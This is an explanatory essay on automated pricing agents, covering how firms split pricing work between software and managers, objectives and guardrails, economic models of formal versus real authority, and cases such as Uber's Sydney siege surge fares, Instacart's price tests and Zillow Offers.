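# Automated pricing agents and the decisions people keep

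## What does a pricing agent do, and how can people share the work with it?

A pricing agent is software that chooses prices and can apply them. Airlines and hotels have used such software for decades, and cheap subscriptions now let a small shop on Amazon or eBay reprice hundreds of products automatically. Some agents follow one rule, such as staying five euros above the cheapest rival. Others forecast demand, learn from the results of their own earlier prices, or read a customer's request and negotiate.

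People still have to decide what a firm's prices should achieve. The price that earns the most this month may lose the firm customers next year or strike people as unfair, and a firm can't tell from sales data how much that should matter. Firms therefore tend to split the work. People set the objective and limits in advance, and software makes the routine pricing decisions, which are frequent, small and reversible. Managers keep the strategic trade-offs, such as profit now against market share later, where aims conflict and can't be ranked from the data. People disagree about which decisions software should make and who is responsible for a price that no person chose.

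### From cost to published price

The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes the usual steps in automated pricing. The software takes in data on prices, sales volumes and stock, then forecasts demand and estimates how strongly buyers respond to price. It compares candidate prices against a goal such as revenue, profit or market share, allowing for what rivals may do, and applies the best price immediately or almost immediately.

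An invented example shows the arithmetic. An online shop buys a kettle for €30 and sells it for €50. The €20 difference is its margin, 40% of the price. A rival has just cut its own price, and the software forecasts that the shop will sell 100 kettles next week if it does nothing. To judge a cut, the software needs the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in units sold divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose it estimates −3, so that a 1% cut brings about 3% more sales. The options then look like this:

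| Price | Forecast weekly sales | Revenue | Profit after the cost of the kettles |
|---|---|---|---|
| €55 | 75 | €4,132 | €1,878 |
| €50 | 100 | €5,000 | €2,000 |
| €45 | 137 | €6,173 | €2,058 |
| €40 | 195 | €7,813 | €1,953 |
| €36 | 268 | €9,645 | €1,608 |

Profit is highest at €45. When the elasticity is a constant −e, with e above 1, and each unit costs c, the most profitable price is c × e / (e − 1), here 30 × 3 / 2. Limited stock can raise the best price. If the shop has only 120 kettles to sell before next week's delivery, it would sell out at €45 while people still wanted to buy, so it does better at about €47, where forecast sales match its stock.

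If the true figure is −2 instead of −3, the cut to €45 sells only 123 kettles and weekly profit falls to €1,852, which is worse than leaving the price alone. Vendors disclose little about how they arrive at such estimates. For *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) examined the websites and trial accounts of 130 firms selling 185 products that can change prices automatically. The vendors that explained how they trained their products usually relied on the seller's past sales or on A/B tests, which try out different prices and compare the results. Past sales can mislead. If a shop raises its kettle prices every December, when more people buy kettles anyway, its sales records will seem to show that higher prices increase sales.

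Finally, the software publishes the €45 price to the web shop, the marketplace or an electronic shelf label, and the resulting sales become data for the next round. The sales channel can limit how quickly prices change. Calzolari and Hanspach know from their own experience with Amazon that it restricts how often a seller may change a price, whatever the repricing vendor promises. Supermarkets are slower still. Asa Farquhar of Relex Solutions, a retail technology company, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* that retailers typically update electronic shelf prices on a regular schedule, often weekly.

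The kettle is an example of dynamic pricing, in which the price changes over time as demand, stock or competition changes, but every buyer at a given moment sees the same price. Personalised pricing sets different prices for different buyers based on data about them, such as location or browsing history. Either kind of pricing can be done by a person or by software. A market trader who marks down strawberries at closing time, for example, is using dynamic pricing. Some cases fit neither definition. Shoppers on the grocery delivery service Instacart saw different prices for the same item in the same store, and Instacart said it had assigned them to test groups at random, without using their personal information. Of the 185 products in Calzolari and Hanspach's sample, 59 are advertised as offering personalised or segmented prices, but the two economists found no obvious example in the user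 interfaces they inspected.

### Four kinds of agent

The simplest agents follow fixed repricing rules that the user configures. They need a feed of rivals' prices, the seller's costs, and a lowest and highest price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) recreates a typical control panel for a laboratory experiment. The user picks a starting price, one reaction for when the seller holds the "Buy Box" (the slot on an Amazon product page that features a single seller's offer), another for when the seller has lost it, and an instruction for prices that would go above or below the range. Even with only nine possible prices, this allows 67,068 distinct strategies. Commercial tools add more conditions. One vendor offers an "oscillate" rule, which undercuts rivals until the price reaches a set minimum and then jumps the price back up. Such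 rules don't account for demand, so a rule that undercuts by a cent will do so even if nobody was going to buy from the rival.

Forecast-and-optimise systems work as in the kettle example. They need a decent sales history as well as costs and stock, and they can raise or lower a price even when no rival has changed its own. Hillenbrand and colleagues place "predictive pricing engines" in a similar category. Outside suppliers run these engines on large external datasets, often for one industry such as rentals or petrol. ProMarket's *Pricing Algorithms Aren't Colluding, Yet* argues that regressions and other traditional methods, together with human expertise, give most companies a sound basis for prices.

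A self-learning algorithm starts with fewer instructions, but it needs a goal and a great many trials. In Q-learning, a common method in the research literature, the software keeps a score for each price in each market situation, tries prices, and adjusts the scores according to the immediate and later profit. The method learns slowly, and trying bad prices on real customers loses money. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, trained their algorithm in a simulated market against other algorithms and froze its strategy before any human participant encountered it. They regard this as close to how firms often deploy the technique. An algorithm that keeps learning after launch is harder to supervise, because it may set a different price in the same market conditions next month.

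Language-model agents add the ability to handle text. The consultancy McKinsey claims in *B2B pricing* that such systems can take in a customer's request for proposals, clarify what the customer wants, draft a response and negotiate terms. They need access to the firm's data and tools, and a statement of what they may concede. In Project Vend, Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office shop and set its prices. Often, though, the language model doesn't calculate the price. In the retail systems that the consultancy BCG describes, separate quantitative engines do that, and the agents watch for changes, call the engines and explain the results to merchants. A language model can also help a person write fixed rules, as the chatbot in Hillenbrand and colleagues' experiment did. One system can therefore combine the four kinds, and a firm that says it uses "AI pricing" may mean any of them.

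### Four ways to share the work

If at two in the morning the software selects a price cut from €50 to €45 for the kettle, what happens next depends on how the firm has divided the work between the software and its staff.

In recommendation mode, the agent shows a pricing manager a suggested price of €45, and she sets the price herself. She may enter €45, choose €48 because she knows the rival's kettle has a faulty lid, or leave the price at €50. If she is on holiday, it stays at €50. Hotels use algorithms this way to price rooms, according to research that Normann and colleagues cite. The design of the screen also matters. In their own experiment, the suggested price was already in the entry field, so accepting it took less effort than replacing it.

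In approval mode, the software prepares the price change, but a person must approve it before it takes effect. While the manager is on holiday, the kettle again stays at €50. BCG describes something like this as normal in retail today, with software recommending a price and several people, from the category merchant up to the chief merchant, reviewing it before it takes effect. The rival's sale may be over before they finish the review.

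Under default automation, the agent's price takes effect unless a person overrides it. The agent raises the kettle's price to €45 at two in the morning, and the manager can change it when she arrives at nine, but a few customers have already paid it. Normann and colleagues point to a large e-commerce firm whose algorithms set all prices by default, though people can overwrite them. Zalando, the online fashion retailer, also lets people override its algorithm.

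Under full delegation, the agent sets the kettle's price to €45 and nobody can change it until the agreed period ends. The clearest example is a laboratory experiment by Normann and colleagues. In one version, participants who handed pricing to the algorithm had to accept its prices for a whole series of rounds; in another, they could overrule it every round. More people adopted the algorithm when they could overrule it. Most commercial software has an off switch, so full delegation is probably unusual. But a firm can end up close to it. Of the 50 products in Calzolari and Hanspach's sample with an advertised repricing speed, 21 are described as "instant", and a right to override is little use if the price has changed again before anyone looks.

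The choice is unavoidable because there are so many prices. Suppose a retailer with 40,000 products wants a person to check every price once a week, at 30 seconds each. That would take about 333 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than eight people. Daily checks would take seven times as long. Thirty seconds is also enough to compare a product's old price with its new one, but hardly enough to judge whether an elasticity of −3 is believable. If the retailer instead lets prices take effect by default and sends only 1% of them to a person, that person can spend five minutes on each of those 400 prices and still need only about 33 hours. Passing selected decisions to a person is called escalation, and it works only if the conditions for escalating a price pick out the ones that need a person's judgment.

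McKinsey describes a distributor with annual sales of $15 billion and more than 1.5 million product lines that used a pricing "copilot" to recommend several hundred thousand price changes a week. McKinsey says employees spent the next month checking and approving the changes before they took effect. At 30 seconds each, even 200,000 changes would take almost 1,700 hours, and McKinsey doesn't explain how the teams managed it. They most likely approved changes in groups and looked closely at only a few, so approval of a typical price probably didn't mean that anyone had examined it closely.

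### Objective, limits, price

Setting the kettle's price is the lowest of three levels of decision. Above it is the choice of limits, or guardrails, that the agent may not cross: a minimum price, a maximum price and a maximum change per week. Above that is the choice of objective, the quantity the agent has to maximise.

The kettle table shows why the layers need separate attention. If the software's objective is profit, it sets the price at €45. If the objective is revenue, it keeps cutting the price, because with an elasticity of −3 every cut brings in more money. At €30 the shop would take in nearly €14,000 a week and make no profit. Only a guardrail stops this. With a floor of €36, the agent charges €36, and the shop makes about €450 a week less than it would at €45. A manager who then reviews the individual price will find that it respects the limit and serves the objective. The mistake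 is in the objective itself, two layers up, so checking individual prices would not reveal it.

The best argument for keeping people at the upper layers is that few decisions are made there, and each one affects thousands of prices. BCG recommends much the same division. It says leaders should decide how to balance growth against margin and the short term against the long term, and how hard to push on price leadership, while agents act on those priorities within guardrails. BCG advises companies on building such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the advice, but the kettle calculation supports this part of it.

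Commercial products already expose the layers to some degree. Calzolari and Hanspach found tools that let a seller choose between turning stock over quickly and earning the most per unit, and others that vendors advertise for maximising revenue. They suspect that some buyers of these tools are managers whose bonuses depend on revenue, in which case the software's objective would reflect a pay scheme more than a strategy. The objective is harder to identify in fixed-rule agents. A rule such as "undercut the cheapest rival by one cent" contains limits and a method but no stated objective, and the firm may never have discussed what the undercutting was meant to achieve.

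### How far has it spread?

Firms rarely disclose how they set prices, and the available figures measure different things. Ordinary repricing software is well established in online retail. A 2017 European Commission inquiry found that a majority of online firms tracked competitors' prices, and that two-thirds of the firms that tracked them used algorithmic pricing software. Calzolari and Hanspach report an estimate for Bol.com, the leading marketplace for Dutch and Belgian online shoppers, that over half of its sellers may use such software. Most of the software is simple. In September 2026, Hillenbrand and colleagues still described rule-based tools as vastly more common in e-commerce than complex AI, although the study they rely on dates from 2023.

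Economists worry most about self-learning algorithms, but the evidence that sellers use them is thin. Vendors described 50 of the 185 products in Calzolari and Hanspach's sample, or 27%, as self-learning. Normann and colleagues cite this as a share of companies, but it is a share of products. It also relies on unverified marketing claims from October 2021 and doesn't show how many sellers bought those products. Normann and colleagues do point to published accounts of companies using self-learning algorithms, so ProMarket goes too far in doubting that firms use them at all. Its reasons are that the algorithms need careful tuning and tend to ignore factors like seasonality. Friberg, in *Pricing Algorithms*, had data on which software each Swedish petrol station ran from 2021 to 2023 and found only a handful using AI of any sort.

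Broader measures show that the use of AI in pricing is growing, but they don't separate systems that recommend a price from those that change it unasked. Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), in *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, found that the share of American pricing job advertisements that mention AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024. Larger firms were much more likely to post them. The biggest advertiser was the consultancy Deloitte, which suggests that the measure includes jobs advising on pricing as well as jobs at firms that automate their own. In a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders by the consultancy Simon-Kucher, reported by the Los Angeles Times, 28% said they used AI for "real-time price optimization". Hudes (2026), in *Competition Bureau hears of affordability, privacy concerns over algorithmic pricing*, reports that Canada's Competition Bureau has noted more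 than 60 companies in the country that use automated systems to help set prices. In physical shops, Farquhar of Relex calls price changes during the day "exceedingly rare" in grocery and general merchandise.

Agents built on language models are at an even earlier stage. In November 2025, McKinsey surveyed 419 people responsible for pricing in business-to-business firms. Between 65 and 85% expected their organisations to adopt generative or agentic AI in pricing within one to three years. Only about 5 to 10% had fully scaled agentic AI in any use, and another 40 to 60% said they were scaling it. These figures may overstate adoption in pricing, because McKinsey's breakdown by activity puts current use of agentic AI near zero for setting list prices, preparing quotes and approving discounts. BCG says a few leading retailers have begun building such agents and most haven't started.

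In a 2026 Bank of England survey, about a third of firms said they intended to introduce market-responsive pricing tools within twelve months, up from roughly one in five the year before (Sledge, 2026, *Supermarkets set to introduce 'dynamic pricing' as Bank of England warns*). Those tools include electronic displays and ordinary algorithms as well as AI, so a firm could carry out its plan in full and still have a person approve every price.

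## Which pricing decisions should people keep?

The argument for leaving objectives to people and routine prices to software is that an optimiser needs a quantity to maximise, and someone has to choose it. Sales data can show what each price is likely to bring in, but not how much a firm should care about profit compared with growth or goodwill. The argument is mostly sound, but it doesn't show that anyone needs to check the prices the software sets.

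### What the data can't settle

Suppose a shop sells 100 − p toasters a week at a price of p euros, and each toaster costs it €20. The owner wants both profit and growth, and she uses revenue as a rough measure of growth. She tells her pricing agent to maximise profit + λ × revenue, where λ is the weight she puts on revenue. The price that maximises this sum is 50 + 10 / (1 + λ) euros.

| λ | Price | Toasters sold | Profit | Revenue |
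|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €60 | 40 | €1,600 | €2,400 |
| 1 | €55 | 45 | €1,575 | €2,475 |
| 3 | €52.50 | 47.5 | €1,544 | €2,494 |
| Revenue only | €50 | 50 | €1,500 | €2,500 |

Going from λ = 0 to λ = 1 costs the shop €25 of profit a week and brings in €75 more revenue. Two managers with the same perfect forecast could disagree about whether that is a good trade, and another year of sales data wouldn't settle it. The data do narrow the owner's choice to prices between €50 and €60. At €65, for example, the shop would make the same profit as at €55 and take €200 less revenue, so €65 is a mistake for anyone who cares about either.

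One reasonable objection is that firms often want revenue only because today's customers bring profit later. If each toaster sold now leads to €10 of later profit, the agent can maximise (p − 20 + 10) × (100 − p) and arrive at €55 without any λ. A shop could estimate that €10 from its records of returning customers, which would turn a seemingly strategic question into mostly one of measurement. But the estimate might take years to get right. Someone would also have to decide how far ahead to look, and whether it is acceptable to charge more to people who have nowhere else to shop. As measurement improves, managers should expect it to replace their judgement on some strategic questions, but not on what the firm is for.

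If nobody enters a value for λ, the agent runs at zero, and an engineer has in effect decided that growth doesn't matter. Candelon, Andres and Manchon (2026) argue in *Your AI is already setting prices* that many companies have made such choices by default, through whatever their data scientists optimised last quarter. Two of the three work for a private equity firm and the third advises chief executives on pricing, so they have a commercial interest here, but the toaster example supports them on this point.

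### Does anyone need to check the prices?

Once the owner has set λ at 1 and the forecast is 100 − p, the price of €55 follows by arithmetic. A manager who changes it to €58 may disagree about λ. If so, she should argue for a different λ, which would apply to every product, instead of changing only the toaster's price.

She may also know something about demand that the software has no record of. Suppose the rival across the street is closing for repairs next week, and demand will be 120 − p. With λ at 0, the best price is now €70, which would earn a profit of €2,500, while the software's €60 would earn €2,400, so her knowledge is worth €100 that week.

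A price may show that the agent's objective left something out. An agent that triples the price of bottled water during a flood is doing what its owner told it to do, and the owner may realize only then that she wanted something else. This seems to me the best reason for people to look at some prices, though not necessarily all of them, even where the software forecasts better than they do.

Whether a check is worth making depends on four quantities: the chance q that the price is wrong, the chance d that the reviewer notices and fixes it, the loss L that this would prevent, and the cost c of the check. The check pays when q × d × L is greater than c. In the earlier kettle example, a wrong estimate of elasticity cost the shop €148 a week, or about €21 if someone corrected it after a day. Thirty seconds of staff time at €30 an hour costs €0.25. If one price in a hundred is wrong and a quick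 glance catches a tenth of the errors, the check saves about €0.02. For a firm that buys houses, the same error rate might put $15,000 at stake each time. An hour of an analyst's attention that costs $50 and catches half the errors then saves $75. (Both calculations leave out the damage a reviewer does by changing a price that was right.)

### Criteria for delegating

Most of the usual criteria for delegation work by changing one of those four quantities. When prices are set frequently, checking them costs more in total and reviewers have less attention for each price. The software also gets more data. But frequency is weak evidence of whether the software's prices are any good, and a mistake repeated across many prices adds up to a large one.

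Fast feedback reduces the loss from a pricing error, because the seller can see the error in the next day's sales. A price in a two-year supply contract gets no such quick correction. Slow feedback makes human judgement worse too, because a manager who waits two years to learn whether she was right gets little practice. Risking less on each slow decision, whoever makes it, is therefore a better response than the common one of leaving such decisions to people.

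Pricing decisions can be harder to reverse than they seem. The shop can put the kettle back to €50 tomorrow, but a large customer who got 20% off once will ask for it again, and a rival that matched the cut may not follow the price back up. Candelon and colleagues ask whether a firm can reverse a decision quickly without "creating a toxic precedent", which is more useful than asking whether it can restore the old price. The possible loss is also easy to misjudge, because a ten-cent error that is trivial on one product may not be trivial across a whole catalogue.

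A reviewer is more likely to correct a pricing mistake if they know something the software doesn't, such as that a rival has closed. Experience of the market doesn't help if the sales data already reflect it. If the same kind of knowledge keeps coming up, the firm can often record it and give it to the agent, which removes the reason for human review.

Unlike the others, the last criterion concerns losses that don't appear in sales records. A customer who thinks a shop is cheating her may still buy a kettle this week. A manufacturer may stop supplying a retailer that keeps discounting its premium brand, and a regulator may open an inquiry. The agent can't take account of these effects unless someone has put them into its objective or limits, even if the pricing decision is made often, shows results quickly and is easy to reverse.

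Candelon and colleagues offer a shorter test, the "4Rs". A firm should fully delegate a pricing decision only if it is reversible, routine, bound by explicit rules, and repairable without a public crisis. This is too strict for individual prices, since almost any price could cause a scandal at the wrong time. It works better for classes of prices, such as kettles in ordinary weeks, with the exceptions set out in advance. The test also leaves out whether the reviewer knows anything useful, so a person may do no better on a decision that fails all four criteria.

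### The right to overrule

Firms often answer these worries by giving a manager the right to overrule the software. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain why that right may give the manager little control. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.

In their model, a boss and a subordinate have to choose one project from several. The boss learns what each project would pay with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Either can improve the odds by working harder. The boss's favourite project earns her B. The subordinate's favourite earns her αB on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how closely their interests agree. A boss with formal authority picks her own favourite when she knows the payoffs. When she doesn't, she accepts the subordinate's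 proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If she gives the subordinate formal authority, she can expect

eαB + (1 − e)EB.

For given levels of effort, the difference is Ee(1 − α)B, so the right to overrule matters only when both of them know the payoffs and disagree about what to do.

Suppose the boss is a pricing manager and the subordinate is software. She can work out the best price one time in five, the software finds its preferred price nine times in ten, α is 0.8 and the best price is worth €100. She can expect €77.60 with the right to overrule the software and €74 without it, so the right is worth €3.60. Four times in five she can't work out the best price and rubber-stamps whatever the software proposes, which is sensible given what she knows. Aghion and Tirole predict more rubber-stamping when a superior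 oversees many subordinates or has to decide quickly, and a manager responsible for 40,000 prices faces both problems.

Only part of the theory applies to software. In the original model, a major benefit of giving up formal authority is that the subordinate works harder when nobody can overrule him. Software doesn't need that motivation, so the remaining benefit is that the manager saves time. In one variant of the model, even an uninformed boss can get some use out of a veto by refusing every proposal until the subordinate proves it won't make a loss. Similarly, a manager who knows nothing about demand can require every price to cover its cost.

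Aghion and Tirole also describe an arrangement that resembles default automation. Under "contingent delegation", the subordinate acts without approval, and the superior reviews the result afterwards and reverses the decision only if the gain exceeds the cost of reversing it. This suits kettles, where changing the price back costs almost nothing. They note that companies have traditionally kept decisions about image and strategy, such as advertising and bargaining with unions, at the centre and left purchasing and short-term investment to divisions. That pattern fits their theory, though they say only more thorough studies could settle the matter. Pricing is hard to assign this way because the same price can be both a routine decision and a matter of image or strategy.

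In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) adapted this model to a firm that must give either an employee or an AI the final say. The AI finds the firm's best option with probability E at no extra cost. The employee has to work to find out anything, and her favourite option may differ from the firm's. As the AI improves, she works less, because her effort changes the outcome less often. The economists describe this danger as people who "fall asleep at the wheel". She works harder if she has the final say than if she is only a backup.

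The table below uses invented numbers in their model, with the simplest effort cost they consider. The firm gains €100 from its best option and €90 from the employee's favourite. The employee benefits half as much from the firm's best option as from her own favourite.

| How often the AI finds the best option | Who has the final say | How often the employee finds her favourite | Firm's expected payoff |
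|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Employee | 100% | €90 |
| 80% | Employee | 60% | €86 |
| 80% | AI | 20% | €84 |
| 95% | Employee | 53% | €92 |
| 95% | AI | 5% | €95 |

An AI that is right 80% of the time leaves this firm worse off than having no AI, because the AI contributes less than the firm loses when the employee eases off. At 95% the firm gains, and it gains most by giving the AI the final say. These results depend heavily on the table's first row, which assumes that an employee working alone always finds her answer. Nobody with thousands of products to price comes close to that, so I read the table as a warning about incentives and not as a forecast.

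The model also assumes that whenever the AI finds an answer, it is the one the firm wants. In the toaster shop, that would mean someone had already chosen the right λ. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that giving an AI the correct objective is difficult, but they set the problem aside. Both papers are theoretical and deal with one-off choices, so they fit an unusual contract better than repeated changes to a kettle's price.

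Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a manager who can overrule the software but has less information than it does will approve nearly everything, so the software will have real authority even though she formally has the final say. Athey and colleagues' model predicts that her information will also get worse as the software improves, because studying the market will seldom change the price, though having the final say slows the decline. If both are right, requiring her approval is a poor safeguard. A firm would do better to give her fewer decisions, chosen because she is likely to know something about them. It can't count on her to choose which decisions to keep. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019) show in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will hand some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

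### When small changes add up

The main objection to delegating routine prices is that thousands of them can add up to a policy nobody chose. Suppose a supermarket chain's agent raises prices a few cents at a time in stores far from the nearest rival. Each change is reversible and well supported by sales data. After a year, people without cars pay 6% more than people who can drive to a competitor. The chain's directors would never have approved this policy, but they don't learn about it until a newspaper reports it.

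Criteria like frequency and reversibility apply to one price at a time, so they miss the cumulative effect of many prices on customers' trust. Candelon and colleagues say that firms rarely audit this effect, even though a pricing agent's decisions can each be defensible. In their example, an agent learned six months ago that a group of clients would accept a 15% premium, and it keeps applying the premium because no single decision triggers a review. They also describe a fashion platform where software made 17,000 pricing decisions a day. Margins rose 8% in 21 days, but three months later sales were down 40%. They don't name the platform, so outsiders can't check the story, and they don't say how much of the fall came from the prices rather than other possible causes, such as the end of a season.

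The usual reply is that managers should review summary figures. Once a month, someone at the supermarket could check average prices by area, the share of customers who return, and the number of complaints. That is perhaps thirty figures instead of forty thousand. I think this mostly answers the objection. The pattern shows up in these figures but is almost impossible to see in any single price, so a person approving each of the supermarket's changes by hand would have missed it too. The objection therefore applies to human review of individual prices about as much as to automation.

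Reviewing totals has weaknesses, though. It catches only the patterns that someone thought to look for, so a chain that never compares prices by area will not find a gap between areas. To learn whether new prices caused a 40% fall in sales, a firm also has to know what would have happened under the old prices, which may mean leaving some shops or products on them. The choice of figures matters as much as the timing of the review. If the fashion platform's managers had held a review on day 21 and looked only at margins, they would have judged the new prices a success.

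Periodic review is also no use against harm that arrives within an hour.

### Uber's fares during the Sydney siege

In December 2014 a gunman took 17 people hostage in a café in central Sydney. The authorities ordered the public away from the area, and requests for Uber rides exceeded the supply of cars. Uber's surge pricing worked as designed, automatically raising fares to attract drivers. Fares rose to four times their usual level, according to The Next Web's *Uber apologizes for raising fares during the Sydney Siege* (2014). The Conversation's *How does Uber's surge pricing work* put the minimum fare at $100.

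On most of the criteria, fares are well suited to software. They change constantly, Uber can see quickly whether riders accept them, no single fare is large, and the company can refund them, as it did here. Private knowledge and effects outside the sales data are reasons to leave the decision to people. Uber's staff knew there was a siege, but the algorithm only had data showing that more people wanted cars. The ride data also didn't show the damage to the company's name, and the morning would have looked like one of strong demand.

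Uber already had people in charge during the siege. They had the information and the power to intervene, but at first they left the surge running. The company defended the higher fares on Twitter as a way of bringing in more drivers, and offered free rides only after an outcry. In *An Apology* (Curran, 2014), Uber's Sydney team wrote that they "didn't stop surge pricing immediately" and called this "the wrong decision".

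Uber's defence was plausible. If higher fares drew drivers to the area, more people could leave, and a low fare doesn't help someone who can't find a car. Curran gives no figures on how many drivers came. But the extra cars didn't help anyone who couldn't pay $100. Ride data can't determine how to weigh those two considerations, so this was a strategic trade-off, and Uber's staff had to make it in public during an emergency.

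Uber's promise afterwards to "standardise a global policy" for emergencies suggests that it had no adequate one before. It needed managers to decide beforehand what fares should do in a disaster, and a way to pass the decision to a person when a disaster seemed to be under way. Reviewing fares one by one wouldn't have helped. The software could still have set fares in ordinary conditions.

### Instacart's price tests

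Unlike Uber's trouble, which came from a single event, Instacart's came from price tests that ran in the background until outsiders measured them. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups, Groundwork Collaborative and More Perfect Union, published their investigation of the tests in December 2025. Instacart had offered almost three in four of the grocery items they examined at more than one price (Fortune, 2025). Identical baskets cost some shoppers up to 23% more, which the investigators estimated could come to about $1,200 a year for a family of four. Instacart told CBS News that the estimate reflected an "atypical" basket with the greatest possible price difference on every item (*Why AI could end the price tag as we know it*).

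Instacart ended the tests within weeks. In its statement, *Ending Item Price Tests on Instacart*, it denies that they were dynamic or surveillance pricing and says it never based the prices on supply or demand, personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour. It also says that only a small number of retailers took part, but concedes that the tests "missed the mark for some customers". Retailers still set their own prices on the platform and may charge different prices in different stores, but two families who shop from the same store at the same time now see the same prices.

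Random tests are a good way to estimate how demand responds to price because seasonal demand doesn't distort them as it can distort past sales. Each test was small and temporary, and produced results quickly. Someone reviewing the prices individually would have found each jar of peanut butter plausibly priced.

The decision to test on people at all needed a senior person's judgement, since every such test charges some customers more than others for the same thing. Instacart bought Eversight, the maker of the testing software, in 2022 and offered the tool to retailers, so somebody chose this policy. Perhaps nobody properly weighed it against the reaction if customers found out. That reaction was political as well as commercial. Consumer Reports lists a proposed federal law against some individualised pricing and a reported investigation by the Federal Trade Commission. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic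 leader in the Senate, called the practice "creepy, costly, and unfair" in a statement published by Senate Democrats. Instacart couldn't make the lawmakers lose interest, even though it could restore a uniform price in a day.

A firm can also settle such a question before anything goes wrong. After Groundwork Collaborative wrote about Walmart's patent applications for technology that could support individualised prices, a Walmart executive vice president replied in a public letter. According to CBS News, he wrote that the retailer "does not and will not" use a customer's income, shopping history or urgency to set an individual price, and that it doesn't raise prices on a hot afternoon. Outsiders can't easily verify this, but such a policy is a sound way to divide the work, because managers make one decision about fairness that covers every price the software sets.

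### Zillow Offers

When Zillow was buying and reselling houses, its managers allegedly overrode the algorithm on a large scale. This case is a reason to question whether people reliably supply the wisdom that pricing software lacks, even though the Sydney and Instacart cases may suggest that they do.

In 2018 the American property website Zillow launched Zillow Offers, which made cash offers to homeowners, renovated the houses it bought and resold them. The agent's price was the price Zillow paid, so setting it too high cost the company money directly. This was a poor candidate for delegation on almost every criterion. A single mistake could cost tens of thousands of dollars. Zillow had to forecast prices six months or more ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. It also couldn't return a house after buying it. Someone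 who had walked through the house might also know things about it that weren't in any database.

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down its stock of houses by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth (Zillow Group, 2021). It had bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). Chief executive Rich Barton blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices", which sounds like a failure of the algorithm.

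Shareholders who sued the company give a different account. A federal court summarised their allegations, without finding them true, when it refused to dismiss most of the case in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2022). Barton had set a target of 5,000 homes a month, and Zillow was behind its rivals. In a programme called "Project Ketchup", managers allegedly added "overlays" that raised offers well above the prices indicated by both the algorithm and the company's pricing analysts. The alleged increase averaged between 4 and 8% from about the start of June to August 2021. The same court's 2024 order on class certification gives a maximum of 7%, which doesn't quite fit. That order also includes the claims that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter and that Zillow credited better pricing models and strong demand instead of the overlays.

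According to the complaint published by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, the managers believed the model was underpricing homes in a rising market, and Zillow's own results gave them some reason to think so. Its chief operating officer told investors that the company wanted to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each home, and that it had made nearly 6% in the second quarter. Paying 4 to 8% more would have changed that to between a 2% gain and a 2% loss, roughly Zillow's stated target.

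The actual result was much worse. The 2024 order puts the expected write-downs at up to $569 million on nearly 18,000 homes, or about $32,000 each. Zillow's average sale price that quarter was about $387,000, so the loss was roughly 8% per home. On these rough figures, the overlays alone don't explain the loss. Slower price growth than Zillow expected would help explain it, as would the backlog of unrenovated houses, which the shareholders partly blame on Zillow paying contractors less. Barton's explanation and the shareholders' can both be partly true. If the allegations are right, managers used up the company's margin for error and more than doubled its purchases shortly before the forecasts failed.

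So human strategic judgement did no better than the algorithm at Zillow, and may well have done worse. The argument for leaving growth targets to people still holds, because Zillow couldn't have worked out from any set of house prices how much profit to give up for a larger share of the market. But it doesn't follow that people make such choices well.

The managers allegedly added a few per cent to every offer, which has much the same effect as raising λ in the toaster shop, except that nobody has to write λ down. If Zillow had put a weight on growth into the software's objective instead, the software could have reported the forecast cost of each extra thousand homes before the company bought them. It is unclear whether Barton's team would have bought fewer houses if they had seen that number.

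## How are limits and approvals built into a pricing system?

If a firm wants a decision to stay in force, such as how much weight to give growth, it has to record the decision where the software will apply it and other people can read it. Pricing systems usually do this with a written objective, price limits, rules for when a person must approve, a gradual release, checks on totals, a stop switch and a log.

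The agent shouldn't be able to change any of these itself. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) isn't about pricing, but it describes a suitable arrangement for software built around language models. A separate layer checks each action the agent proposes against a written specification, which only someone with independent authority can change. This matters for an agent like the one that ran Anthropic's office shop, because it reads messages from customers who may be arguing for a discount. The layer can only check what passes through it, so the limits don't apply to prices that a manager uploads in a spreadsheet straight to the web shop.

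### The objective

For the toaster shop, a written objective would consist of the formula profit + λ × revenue, the value of λ, and the name of the person who chose it. This prevents an engineer from setting the trade-off between profit and revenue by accident. The difficulty is mostly in getting managers to agree. A sales director and a finance director can both support "profitable growth" but may not both support λ = 3, which means giving up €56 of weekly profit for €94 of revenue.

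Limits cover some of what the objective leaves out, such as the price of bottled water in a flood, but they can't replace the objective. Luo and Leon-Garcia point out that an agent can stay within its permitted behaviour and still fail at its task, as the revenue-maximising kettle agent did.

### Guardrails

A price floor prevents a misplaced decimal point, or an objective that rewards revenue alone, from making a shop sell at a loss. It also stops the shop from clearing last year's kettles below cost, even when that is the best way to get rid of them. A price ceiling prevents scandalous prices, at the risk of selling something scarce too cheaply. A limit on how much a price can change each week gives people time to notice a mistake, but slows the response to a real change in costs.

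The firm also has to decide what happens when the agent proposes a price outside the limits. Luo and Leon-Garcia's checking layer can allow an action, block it, adjust it or pass it to a person. Suppose the kettle sells for €50 and has a floor of €36. If the agent proposes €35, adjusting the price to €36 makes sense, because the agent probably has good evidence for a low price. If it proposes €4.50 because someone mistyped a rival's price, the same adjustment cuts the price to €36, which on the earlier figures earns about €56 a day less than staying at €50. It is safer to adjust prices that are slightly outside the limits, and to block those that are far outside and alert someone.

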